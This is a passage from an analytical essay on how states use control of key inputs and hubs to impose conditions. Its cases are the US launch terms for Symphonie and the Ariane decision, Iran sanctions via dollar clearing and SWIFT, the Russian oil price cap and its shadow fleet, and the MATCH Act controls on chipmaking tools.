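In 1971 Intelsat's members agreed to permit regional networks that did Intelsat no "significant economic harm", but the United States had just tightened its position on how that harm would be judged. In October 1970 the State Department had said it would launch a European satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members found against it. Intelsat had 77 members, so the support of 26 was enough to prevent such a finding. In February 1971 the department said that two-thirds must vote in favour, which raised the number of supporters needed to 52.

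France and West Germany accepted the limit to experimental use in a launch agreement of June 1974. The satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the result as the end of the dream of a competitor to Intelsat. The buyers kept to the terms, and about forty countries took part in experiments with the satellites over their ten-year lives, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Cheating would have been difficult because a commercial service needs customers and its signals are easy to pick up.

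### How far the restriction led to Ariane

On the night of 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved the rocket later named Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's manufacturer, says the impetus came from the American refusal to launch the two Symphonie satellites without a "draconian non-compete clause". André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, thought Ariane would never have won approval if Washington had sold the launches without special conditions.

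The dates complicate this account, because France and West Germany signed the restrictive launch agreement almost a year after the Ariane decision. If American policy influenced the decision, it did so through NASA's 1968 offer and the arguments over Intelsat that followed.

There is also good evidence that Europe would have built a launcher anyway. European governments had been developing rockets together since the early 1960s, before Symphonie existed. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, record that in July 1970 Belgium, France and West Germany were still determined to have a launcher despite Europa's failures, and agreed with the Netherlands to pay for early work on a larger one. That autumn American officials offered a general promise of launches, limited mainly by Intelsat's rules, in return for a large European contribution to the space shuttle. The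 French minister still refused to give up a European rocket. Venditti adds that in November 1970 the French, German and Belgian delegates warned the others that their countries would build one regardless.

By December 1972 West Germany had changed its mind and its delegates preferred to join the American shuttle programme, while France did not want to pay for a launcher alone. France offered to bear most of the cost and all the development risk if its partners paid 40 per cent, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*. The final bargain gave West Germany a laboratory to fly on the shuttle and Britain a maritime communications satellite, and no country could have its own project without supporting the others. In ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister who chaired the talks, called the American conditions "totally unacceptable" and said they helped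 to bring about the agreement.

American policy also affected what Europeans were willing to pay. In 1971 they agreed to prefer a European launcher only if it cost at most 25 per cent more than a foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay the full cost of production and development. A 1974 American memo suggested that more generous launch terms might weaken European interest and even lead to the cancellation of Ariane.

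France would very probably have kept trying to build a rocket whatever Washington did. It is much less certain that France would have found partners to pay for it without the American conditions, which made partners easier to find.

Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, six years after its approval. In 1970 the chief European negotiator had estimated that a European launcher would cost roughly $1 billion over ten years, about as much as Washington wanted Europe to contribute to the shuttle, though others thought a launcher would cost only half that. Arianespace began selling launches in 1980. Intelsat was an early customer, and its order in the late 1970s had made the plan for a commercial company more credible, according to a first-person account in Via Satellite.

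By the mid-1990s Ariane had more than half of the world's commercial launch market, partly because of American mistakes. The United States had planned to replace its older rockets with the shuttle, but the shuttle was late and then did not fly for more than two years after the 1986 *Challenger* accident. Marsh, in *ESA Nations Ask What Comes After Ariane*, expected Ariane to become the main launcher for Western satellites as a result. Ariane later lost its lead. In October 2025 SpaceDaily reported that the newest version, Ariane 6, had flown three times since its debut, while the American company SpaceX had launched its reusable Falcon 9 well over 100 times that year.

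### Why Britain accepted what France refused

Britain and France faced the same supplier and the same rule, but France had more to lose by obeying. In November 1970 the British minister told the other Europeans that Britain planned no satellites that would conflict with Intelsat, and so saw no reason to help pay for a launcher. Britain would have given up almost nothing by obeying. France wanted to carry telephone and television traffic to its former colonies in Africa, which was some of the business the rule protected, so obeying would have defeated much of the purpose of having a satellite. Japan and India differed similarly over nuclear inspections. Japan relied on American protection and joined the NPT in 1976, so it gave up little by opening its plants to inspectors, while India would have given up the bomb.

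In these cases, a buyer's agreement with the purpose of a rule predicted its response better than its need for the input. Most countries that obey the nuclear rules want their neighbours inspected too, which makes the rules look more powerful than they are.

Having several suppliers weakened the nuclear rules but may also have helped them last. The United States could set the terms for launching Symphonie by itself, and it chose terms that favoured an organisation American companies profited from. The nuclear suppliers had to agree among themselves, and for seventeen years French objections kept their conditions mild enough for most buyers to accept. Those objections also left most of Brazil's and India's plants closed to inspectors.

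Buyers cared less about the price of a substitute when they had more than a commercial reason to want one. Countries that only need electricity can usually buy enriched uranium for less than it would cost to make, so most never built an enrichment plant. Pakistan wanted a weapon and was willing to pay far more than the fuel was worth. Ariane cost about as much as a large share in the shuttle, but ten countries split the cost and could sell launches to recover some of it. France also valued independence for its own sake, as China now does in replacing foreign chips.

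## Dollar payments and tanker insurance: sanctions that reach third countries

The nuclear suppliers and NASA withheld things they made or ran themselves. A government can also attach conditions to services that private companies run, such as international payments and ship insurance, if a few companies under its authority handle most of that business worldwide. After 2018 the United States used access to dollar payments to drive European firms out of Iran, against their own governments' wishes. Since 2022 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, has used shipping and insurance to limit the price of Russian oil sold to countries that never agreed to a limit.

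### Hubs that a state can watch or close

Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". The networks that carry payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most from joining the one everybody else already uses. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can read the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut a user off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

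A country can look for a replacement when it loses one trading partner, but losing access to a hub takes away its means of dealing with almost all of them at once. Authority over a hub is not always enough for a government to cut other countries off. The United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic, but it had few legal powers to make its internet companies shut other countries out, and it thought an open internet served its interests.

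The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT refused to share its records with an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992, but complied when the US Treasury subpoenaed them after the attacks of September 2001. Refusal was difficult because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In March 2012 EU law required it to disconnect Iranian banks, including the central bank. Iran's foreign minister later made ending that ban a priority in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal.

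Farrell and Newman argue that the EU would probably not have acted in 2012 without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition. The second claim was tested in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and the EU tried to save it. SWIFT was based in Europe, but the banks that owned it needed dollars, and it again removed important Iranian banks, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system.

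### How Iran lost its European customers

Suppose a French company sells pumps to an Iranian factory for $10 million. When one foreign bank pays another in dollars, the money usually moves between their accounts at banks in the United States, a process called dollar clearing. Those American banks must refuse payments for Iran because they are subject to American law.

The French company could ask for euros instead, so that the payment never touches the United States. But under secondary sanctions, the US Treasury can bar a foreign bank from holding accounts at American banks if it handles significant business for listed Iranian customers, in any currency. Without those accounts, a French bank could not easily make dollar payments for any of its clients. The pump maker's bank therefore refuses to handle the payment, and the pump maker has no way to collect its money.

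The threat works even if the Treasury rarely carries it out. Say the bank earns €1 million a year from Iranian business and €500 million from clients who need dollars. A 1 per cent chance of losing the dollar business costs it €5 million on average, five times what it earns from Iranian business. Banks had also recently seen the French bank BNP Paribas agree, in 2014, to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

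The oil company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of Iran's largest gas field. In May 2018 it said it would leave unless the US government gave it a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and it had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. It got no waiver and left. The carmaker PSA, the owner of Peugeot, sold no cars in the United States but also suspended its Iranian joint ventures. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

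These firms had signed contracts, and their governments wanted them to stay, so they would not otherwise have left. Their departure is better evidence of power over third countries than most of the nuclear or trade cases.

The sanctions did much less to change Iran's behaviour. From mid-2019 the Iranian government exceeded the deal's limits on enriching uranium. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to less than half a million at times in the next two years. By 2024 they had recovered to around 1.5 million, nearly all of which went to China, much of it to small independent refiners that had little American business to lose.

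### Why the blocking statute and INSTEX failed

The EU already had a law for this situation, and some Europeans now want to use it over chipmaking tools. The blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions and lets them sue for losses the sanctions cause. In August 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added the renewed Iran sanctions to the statute's list.

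The statute could only add a second penalty, not restore a bank's accounts in New York, and the fines that EU countries set were small compared with the American ones. It also did not require anyone to trade with Iran, so a company could leave and say that the business was no longer profitable.

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company that had cancelled its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The court held that if the evidence suggested the company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to prove it had cancelled for another reason. But it also told the German judges to weigh the losses the company would face if it had to keep the customer. A company that stood to lose more from American sanctions therefore had a stronger defence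 for complying with them.

In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX so that Europe and Iran could trade without money crossing between them. For example, an Italian importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a German exporter of medicine to Iran, and in Iran the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower.

INSTEX needed Iranian exports to Europe to balance European exports to Iran, but Iran's main export was oil, which European companies no longer dared to buy. It began with food and medicine, which American sanctions already exempted. It completed its only sale, of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals.

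Greater cooperation from Iran would probably have made little difference to trade on a larger scale. INSTEX offered another way to pay, but a pump exporter risked losing its American customers and lenders for making the sale, however the payment was made. Europe would have had to replace all of those customers and lenders as well.

### A price limit passed along in writing

Farrell and Newman note that before the First World War, British planners could see where strategic goods were going because London was a centre of trade and insurance. Europe's shipping and insurance companies gave the G7 a similar position in 2022. Oil has too many sellers to form a hub, but tankers need insurance because a spill can cost billions of dollars and many ports refuse ships that can't prove they are insured.

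Most owners buy that cover from the International Group of P&I (protection and indemnity) Clubs, an association of insurers owned by shipowners. In the late 1990s, CMS's *P&I clubs under scrutiny* put the clubs' share of the world market at about 90 per cent, and the Group still reports covering a similar share of ocean-going tonnage.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU planned to ban its companies from insuring or financing Russian oil shipments anywhere in the world. The United States feared that this would take millions of barrels a day off the market and raise prices. The G7, the EU and Australia therefore made an exception. From 5 December 2022, their companies could insure or finance a cargo of Russian crude if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Separate limits for refined products followed in February 2023.

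Suppose an Indian refinery buys a cargo through a trader for $58 a barrel. The trader knows the price and keeps the invoice. The Greek shipowner usually does not see the invoice, so the owner asks for a written statement, called an attestation, that the price was within the cap. The insurer, which is even further from the sale, relies on a statement from the shipowner. The rules do not punish a company that relied on a false statement in good faith. At first an insurer could accept one statement for a whole year's policy, but in early 2024 the coalition began to require new ones for each voyage.

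No law requires the Indian refinery to observe the price cap. It accepts the cap to get a Western ship, much as a buyer of reactor parts accepts inspections. The cap also saves the refinery money, so India's acceptance is weak evidence that the coalition has power over India. The burden fell on Russia, which had to decide whether to sell on those terms.

*Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (2022) modelled that decision. It found that a forced discount would hurt Russia more than a limit on export volumes and would leave importing countries better off. It also warned that Russia might refuse to export at the lower price, which would turn the discount into a cut in supply. Instead, Russia mostly kept exporting and found other ships to carry the oil.

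Some sellers also evaded the cap while still using Western ships. The economist Tania Babina and co-authors studied Russian customs records from the first weeks of the cap. They found that cargoes from Pacific ports sold for well above $60, though many of them used Western ships or insurance. A seller could also charge $60 for the oil and overcharge for freight through a company it controlled. An insurer that sees only a signed statement can't detect either practice.

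### The fleet outside the system

Russia turned to what Western governments call the shadow fleet, mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. In October 2025 the shipbroker BRS counted 1,150 ships worldwide carrying sanctioned oil, including oil from Iran and Venezuela, according to S&P Global.

The cap determines how much such a ship is worth. In October 2024 Urals, Russia's main export grade, averaged about $63 a barrel. Selling at the $60 cap on a Western tanker meant giving up $3 a barrel, or about $2 million on a cargo of 700,000 barrels. Some owners were willing to carry Russian oil when they could do so legally. Hellenic Shipping News' *G7 crude tankers return to Russia* reports that as the price approached the cap that autumn, the share of Russian crude on tankers linked to the G7 and its allies rose from 16 to 25 per cent in a month.

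Two years later Urals averaged $101.70 a barrel and the EU's cap was $44.10, according to Free Press Journal's *India Becomes Second-Largest Buyer Of Russian Fossil Fuels In October*. The difference on the same cargo had grown to about $40 million, roughly the price of an ageing tanker of that size in recent years, so a seller could recover the cost of a ship in one voyage.

Tankers owned or insured in the coalition's countries should then have almost disappeared from the trade, but they still carried 37 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), a report for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank. The figure includes refined products, but these earned only a fifth of the revenue, so they probably account for at most about half of the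 37 per cent. A few exempt projects account for a little more. Many of the price statements for the remaining cargoes are probably false.

Sanctioned shadow tankers carried another 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. The EU had by then banned 673 ships from its ports and services, according to gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*, but a ban has less effect on ships that never needed those ports or services.

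Russia has also begun to register the tankers itself. In October 2025, 20 shadow tankers flew the Russian flag and delivered 6 per cent of the fleet's Russian oil. A year later, 62 did, and they delivered 47 per cent. Coastal states can detain a ship flying a false flag much more easily than one registered in Russia. Officials in Sweden and Finland told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian flag can change their calculations about intercepting a ship (*Spain resumes Russian LNG purchases ahead of key deadline, new report reveals*, 2026).

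The coalition also sees less of the trade than it did. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) cites an estimate that ships with their tracking transponders switched off carry about two-fifths of recorded seaborne crude, and that this share jumped when the price cap took effect. The paper uses satellite radar, which detects activity at Russian ports that the tracking records miss. Governments can use radar to observe some of this hidden trade, but it does not show the price paid for the oil.

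### From $60 to $44.10

The coalition left the crude cap at $60 until 2025, even when Russian oil sold for less. The EU then adopted a formula that resets the cap every six months at 15 per cent below the average price of Urals, according to Business Standard's *European Union mulls temporary freeze on Russian crude oil price cap*. The cap fell to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States did not join either cut, as Payne (2026) notes in *EU May Keep Russian Oil Price Cap Unchanged at $44 per Barrel*.

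At the end of February 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Oil prices rose so much that the EU's formula would have raised the cap to at least $65 in July. EU governments suspended the formula until July 2027 instead.

Washington, by contrast, eased some of its sanctions. In March it issued a one-month licence for the sale of Russian oil already at sea, to hold prices down, as Lopez and Yang (2026) report in *Global oil stays above $100 despite US temporarily lifting sanctions*. It later extended the licence. By October it was considering whether to let the owners of blacklisted tankers sell them to legitimate operators, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026).

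The Europeans disagreed among themselves too. Sweden and Finland wanted to abolish the cap and ban all shipping services for Russian oil. Greece and Malta, which have large shipping interests, argued that a ban would only push more oil onto shadow tankers. EU sanctions need every member's vote, so in April the governments put the ban into law but postponed it indefinitely (The Maritime Executive, *EU Defers its Plan to Fully Ban Maritime Services for Russian Oil*, 2026). On 23 November the Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia, but did not explain how it would enforce the ban (PortNews, *EU moves to ban all tankers insured in Russia under new sanctions*, 2026). That proposal also needs a unanimous vote.

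### Estimates of what Russia lost

Before the invasion, Urals usually sold within a few dollars of Brent, the international benchmark. The gap widened to about $30 in spring 2022, months before the cap existed, because many buyers avoided Russian oil. *Holding its ground* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that the gap was still around $30 in early 2023, narrowed to about $12 by autumn 2024, and was back to around $25 by September 2026. The discount therefore reflects more than the cap. Europe's refusal to buy pushed the oil onto longer voyages to Asia, and buyers wanted a lower price to compensate for the risk of sanctions.

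A European Commission report of 24 November 2026 attributes a larger effect to the cap. It estimates that without the cap, Russia's seaborne crude exports would have been worth $30 billion more, and its refined products would have earned another $10 to $15 billion since March. The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026) describes the findings.

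The figure for crude oil looks high if it also covers the period since March. Russia was shipping about 3.5 million barrels a day in October, so a discount of $23 a barrel cost it roughly $2.5 billion a month, or about $20 billion over eight months. The total would reach $30 billion only if discounts were much wider in the spring and the cap caused all of them.

CREA estimates that a stricter cap of $30, fully enforced, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25 per cent in October 2026. Applying the $30 price only to the 37 per cent of oil on Western tankers gives a similar result. Katinas and Raghunandan (2025) had earlier estimated that a $30 cap would have cut revenue by 40 per cent from December 2022 to October 2025. Oil was much cheaper in that period, so a loss of that size is possible only if the cap also lowers the price of most cargoes on shadow tankers. Whether it would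 do so is the main uncertainty in any such estimate. Neither CREA nor the Commission is neutral, since CREA campaigns for tougher sanctions and the Commission was assessing its own policy.

Russia's oil revenue has followed the oil market more closely than the cap. In the year to February 2026, its crude revenue fell by 18 per cent to €85.5 billion, although it exported 6 per cent more than before the invasion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). Then the Iran war began, and Russia earned more from crude in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The International Energy Agency found that October's revenue from crude and refined products was the highest since May, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026). CREA, which also counts gas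 and coal, found that October's revenue was the highest since December 2022.

The Commission estimates that building the shadow fleet cost more than $10 billion. That was a real loss to Russia, but it can keep using the ships for as long as they last.

Secondary sanctions, which had worked on Europeans doing business with Iran, seem to have influenced buyers of Russian oil more than the price cap did. In October 2025 the United States imposed full sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, which exposed their foreign customers and those customers' banks to secondary sanctions. CREA (2026) found that American tariff threats against India, China and Turkey had achieved little, but that these sanctions, combined with an EU ban on fuel made from Russian crude, succeeded. The effect did not last through the war. India's purchases of Russian fossil fuels reached a record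 €6.4 billion in October 2026. High prices account for much of that, but India's crude imports from Russia also rose 10 per cent from the month before.

### Could the insurers have set the price themselves?

The clubs already pooled large claims, which gave them great power. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Annual Review 2011/12* explains that each club paid the first $8 million of a claim and the clubs shared the rest, up to about $7 billion. They also bought reinsurance jointly for the largest claims. A new insurer outside the pool would find it hard to offer cover on that scale, so in principle the clubs could have refused to insure any tanker carrying Russian oil above a price they chose.

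Competition law made that dangerous, because EU law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition unless the benefits justify the restriction and customers share in them. The clubs had needed special permission even to share claims. The European Commission exempted their arrangements in 1985, found some of them too restrictive when the exemption came up for renewal, and granted a second exemption in 1999, which expired in February 2009. The Commission opened an investigation in August 2010 and closed it two years later without declaring the agreements lawful. Its inquiries were "not sufficiently conclusive" to confirm its concerns, according to its *Antitrust* (2012).

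The clubs could defend the pool under competition law because no single club could safely cover a disaster worth billions. They could also defend some shared conditions, such as requiring ships to pass safety inspections, because unsafe ships cause more claims. But a limit on the price of the cargo has nothing to do with the risk of an accident, so if companies with 90 per cent of the market had agreed to impose one, it would have looked like a boycott. SWIFT had a related problem in the 1990s, when it refused to admit the French post office. The Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly, and SWIFT had to open its network to more users.

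A government order largely removes this danger, because EU competition law does not punish companies for conduct that legislation leaves them no choice about. A club that refused Russian cargoes on its own would also lose members to rivals, but when the law binds every club, none can gain by continuing to insure those cargoes.

The clubs also had no commercial reason to start refusing Russian oil, because they are owned by shipowners, some of whom were earning good money from it. Individual companies, including several large oil companies, did refuse it in 2022 without an order, but each decided for itself and others took the business. The clubs kept insuring the trade until the law set a price cap, and then continued to insure oil sold below the cap. SWIFT also waited for a legal requirement. An American campaign group pressed it in January 2012 to drop Iran's banks, and it disconnected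 them in March, when EU law required it to. Its chief executive said that the EU decision "forces SWIFT to take action".

The order bound every club in the Group, but not insurers in Russia or shipowners willing to use them. In 2024 the Group told a British parliamentary committee that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable, and that about 800 tankers had already left its clubs.

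## Chipmaking machines: keeping the suppliers together

The machines that make advanced chips are much harder to replace than Western tanker insurance, which Russia got around within a few years by assembling a fleet that did without it. But the companies that build the machines answer to several governments that disagree about China. Since 2022 the United States has blocked many of its own companies' sales to Chinese chip factories and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law that would apply American rules to Dutch and Japanese machines if the two countries refused to restrict sales themselves.

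### Who makes the machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film. Inspection tools look for defects. A few companies dominate each step:

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens (Germany, through an American business) |
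| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | KLA (United States) |
| Making the leading chips | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (United States) |

Only ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML makes most of them and Nikon makes the rest. ASML relies on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, and builds its light sources in San Diego.

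Keeping these tools from China therefore takes at least three governments. If the United States alone withholds deposition tools, a Chinese factory can buy them from Tokyo Electron. No American company makes advanced lithography machines. The United States could halt ASML's production by cutting off the parts from San Diego, but Intel's factories and TSMC's new ones in Arizona also need ASML's machines.

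### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

The United States had faced a similar problem four decades earlier. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe and had ordered turbines and compressors from companies in Britain, West Germany, Italy and France. The turbines used rotors General Electric had designed. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies working under American licences, even those that had already signed contracts.

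The allied governments refused to comply. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid its companies to obey, and France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to ship its compressors. West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts. The United States barred the companies that shipped from receiving American oil and gas equipment and technology, but General Electric had already delivered about twenty sets of rotors, and a French company had a licence to make more. The Europeans also pointed out that Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before.

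Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, had agreed to supply a French buyer with geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver because of the American ban. In September the District Court of The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the goods or pay a penalty for each day of delay. The court considered the usual grounds for regulating conduct abroad and found that Sensor was a Dutch company, that the protective principle covers a state's security but not its foreign policy in general, and that the sale had no direct effect inside the United States.

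Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to work towards tighter controls on strategic trade, though France denied being party to any such agreement. Soviet gas began to reach Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

### How a chip puts a European machine under American law

Suppose a Dutch company builds a lithography machine for €50 million, mostly from European parts, and sells it to a factory in Shanghai. The machine contains a control chip that cost €20. A company in California designed the chip, and a factory in Taiwan made it with American deposition tools.

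Under the ordinary rule for goods bound for China, the United States claims control over a foreign machine only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. A €20 chip is far below that share. During Donald Trump's first term, an EUV machine ordered by a Chinese customer fell below the threshold then in force, according to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch government, which let the export licence lapse.

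The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of how much a machine's American content is worth. A chip counts as a direct product of American technology if a factory made it with American tools. Under recent versions of the rule, a machine containing such a chip can come under American export law if it is going to certain Chinese factories. The machine's Dutch maker then needs an American licence, even though it bought the chip lawfully. If it ships without one, Washington can fine the company, as it fined Seagate, or cut off its access to American parts and software. The rule reaches so far because almost every chip depends on American design software or equipment.

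### From Huawei to the toolmakers

The rule dates from 1959, but it became a major tool only in 2020. The United States had put Huawei on its list of restricted buyers a year earlier, which stopped many American sales, but TSMC continued to make the chips Huawei designed. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to those chips, and in August to almost any chip made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments in September.

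TSMC is unlikely to have given up Huawei's business without the rule, since Huawei was its second-largest customer and the business had been lawful. The rule was less successful at keeping advanced chips from Huawei over time. Huawei's smartphone sales collapsed, but in August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made on DUV machines.

In October 2022 the United States extended its controls from one company to an industry. It restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, applied the foreign direct product rule to such chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. American toolmakers had to give up these sales immediately, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue selling. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for coordinating such controls, was little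 use because it requires consensus among its 42 members, which include Russia.

The United States therefore negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan and reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for the better immersion machines in September. The delay and the gaps gave Chinese factories time to buy. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

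Washington next claimed authority over two older immersion models. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing, and Amuse on X notes, citing ASML's disclosures, that the Dutch licence requirement replaced the American one. In December 2024 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, including foreign tools that contained even a single chip made with American technology. It exempted about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

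Although these arrangements meant giving up some sales, they had an advantage over defying Washington, because the Dutch government kept the power to issue the licences.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would put that power at risk. The version first introduced in the House (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require American officials to start talks with allied supplier countries as soon as the law took effect. The allies would have 150 days to adopt the required controls, and officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking concrete steps towards them. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would have to apply its own controls to that ally's machines.

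Amuse on X reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 for a version with a 240-day deadline, while the Senate kept the 150-day deadline and the possible extension. This explains why the allies' deadline is five months in some press reports and eight in others.

The bill's test for which tools to cover is close to a legal definition of an indispensable input. A tool qualifies if no country of concern, a group that includes China and Russia, makes a comparable one in high volume on the day the law takes effect. All immersion lithography machines qualify, however old their design. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, a committee amendment removed a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools, leaving immersion lithography as the only technology under the countrywide ban. Under U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a substitute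 text from April, officials could drop other listed items only if they explained their method and certified that the government has no information suggesting that the item qualifies.

Stricter rules would apply to the factories of five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Suppliers could not send parts to these factories or service the machines already there. The introduced bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. It also treats Chinese toolmakers' factories as restricted sites, so a company trying to build a Chinese lithography machine could not buy foreign components for it. That provision targets S, China's best substitute, as well as current chip production.

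Other provisions make the bill easier for allies to accept. Foreign companies' existing factories in China are exempt, which spares South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers. If an ally adopts matching controls, officials may lift the American controls on its exports, but they must reimpose them if the ally weakens its rules. The law would expire after five years.

Congress now plans to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for the last half century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed. Negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that toolmakers could seek American permission to maintain restricted machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, rejected this compromise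 the same day, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German stock analysis. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* points out that applications for a licence can be refused, and that permission to repair an old machine does not allow ASML to sell a new one.

The defence act had not yet passed, and the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

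### How much ASML could lose

Published figures for China's share of ASML's business in 2025 conflict. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent of revenue, while *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 29.1 per cent, or about €9.5 billion. The higher figure is China's share of new system sales, as TrendForce's *ASML Posts Record €9.7B Q4 Revenue* (2026) shows, and excludes servicing and upgrades.

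China provided 33 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2025 and 29 per cent of its total sales, and ASML's *Financial performance* shows that the two figures are consistent. The company sold €24.5 billion of systems, so China's share was about €8.1 billion. That leaves about €1.4 billion of China's €9.5 billion total for servicing and upgrades. In dollars, this is slightly more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives as the usual estimate of ASML's Chinese service revenue.

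ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. It also expects total sales to grow from €32.7 billion to between €44 billion and €45 billion, so sales to China would still be about €9 billion, only slightly less than before. The share would fall mainly because sales elsewhere would grow quickly.

Some of that business comes from sales and services that would remain legal under the bill. JPMorgan's analysts estimate that ASML's revenue in 2028 would be about 10 per cent lower than they otherwise expect. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, puts the fall in earnings per share at about 12 per cent. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Servicing and upgrades in China brought in about 4 per cent of sales in 2025, so his estimate makes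 sense only if it also includes lost machine sales.

ASML could make up some of the loss elsewhere. It expects customers to want more machines in 2027 and 2028 than it can supply, although much of that demand is for EUV machines, which it does not sell to China. American and Japanese toolmakers may be more exposed. Hindustan Times reports that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does.

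### The case that the allies are free-riding

Supporters of the bill say that American companies give up sales to Chinese factories, which then buy the tools from allied companies instead. Suppose a Chinese factory plans to spend $100 million on deposition tools, half from an American supplier and half from a Japanese one. If only the United States bans the sale, the Japanese supplier gets the whole $100 million and the factory gets its tools. If both countries ban it, each supplier loses $50 million and the factory goes without. Each government would therefore prefer that the other impose the ban.

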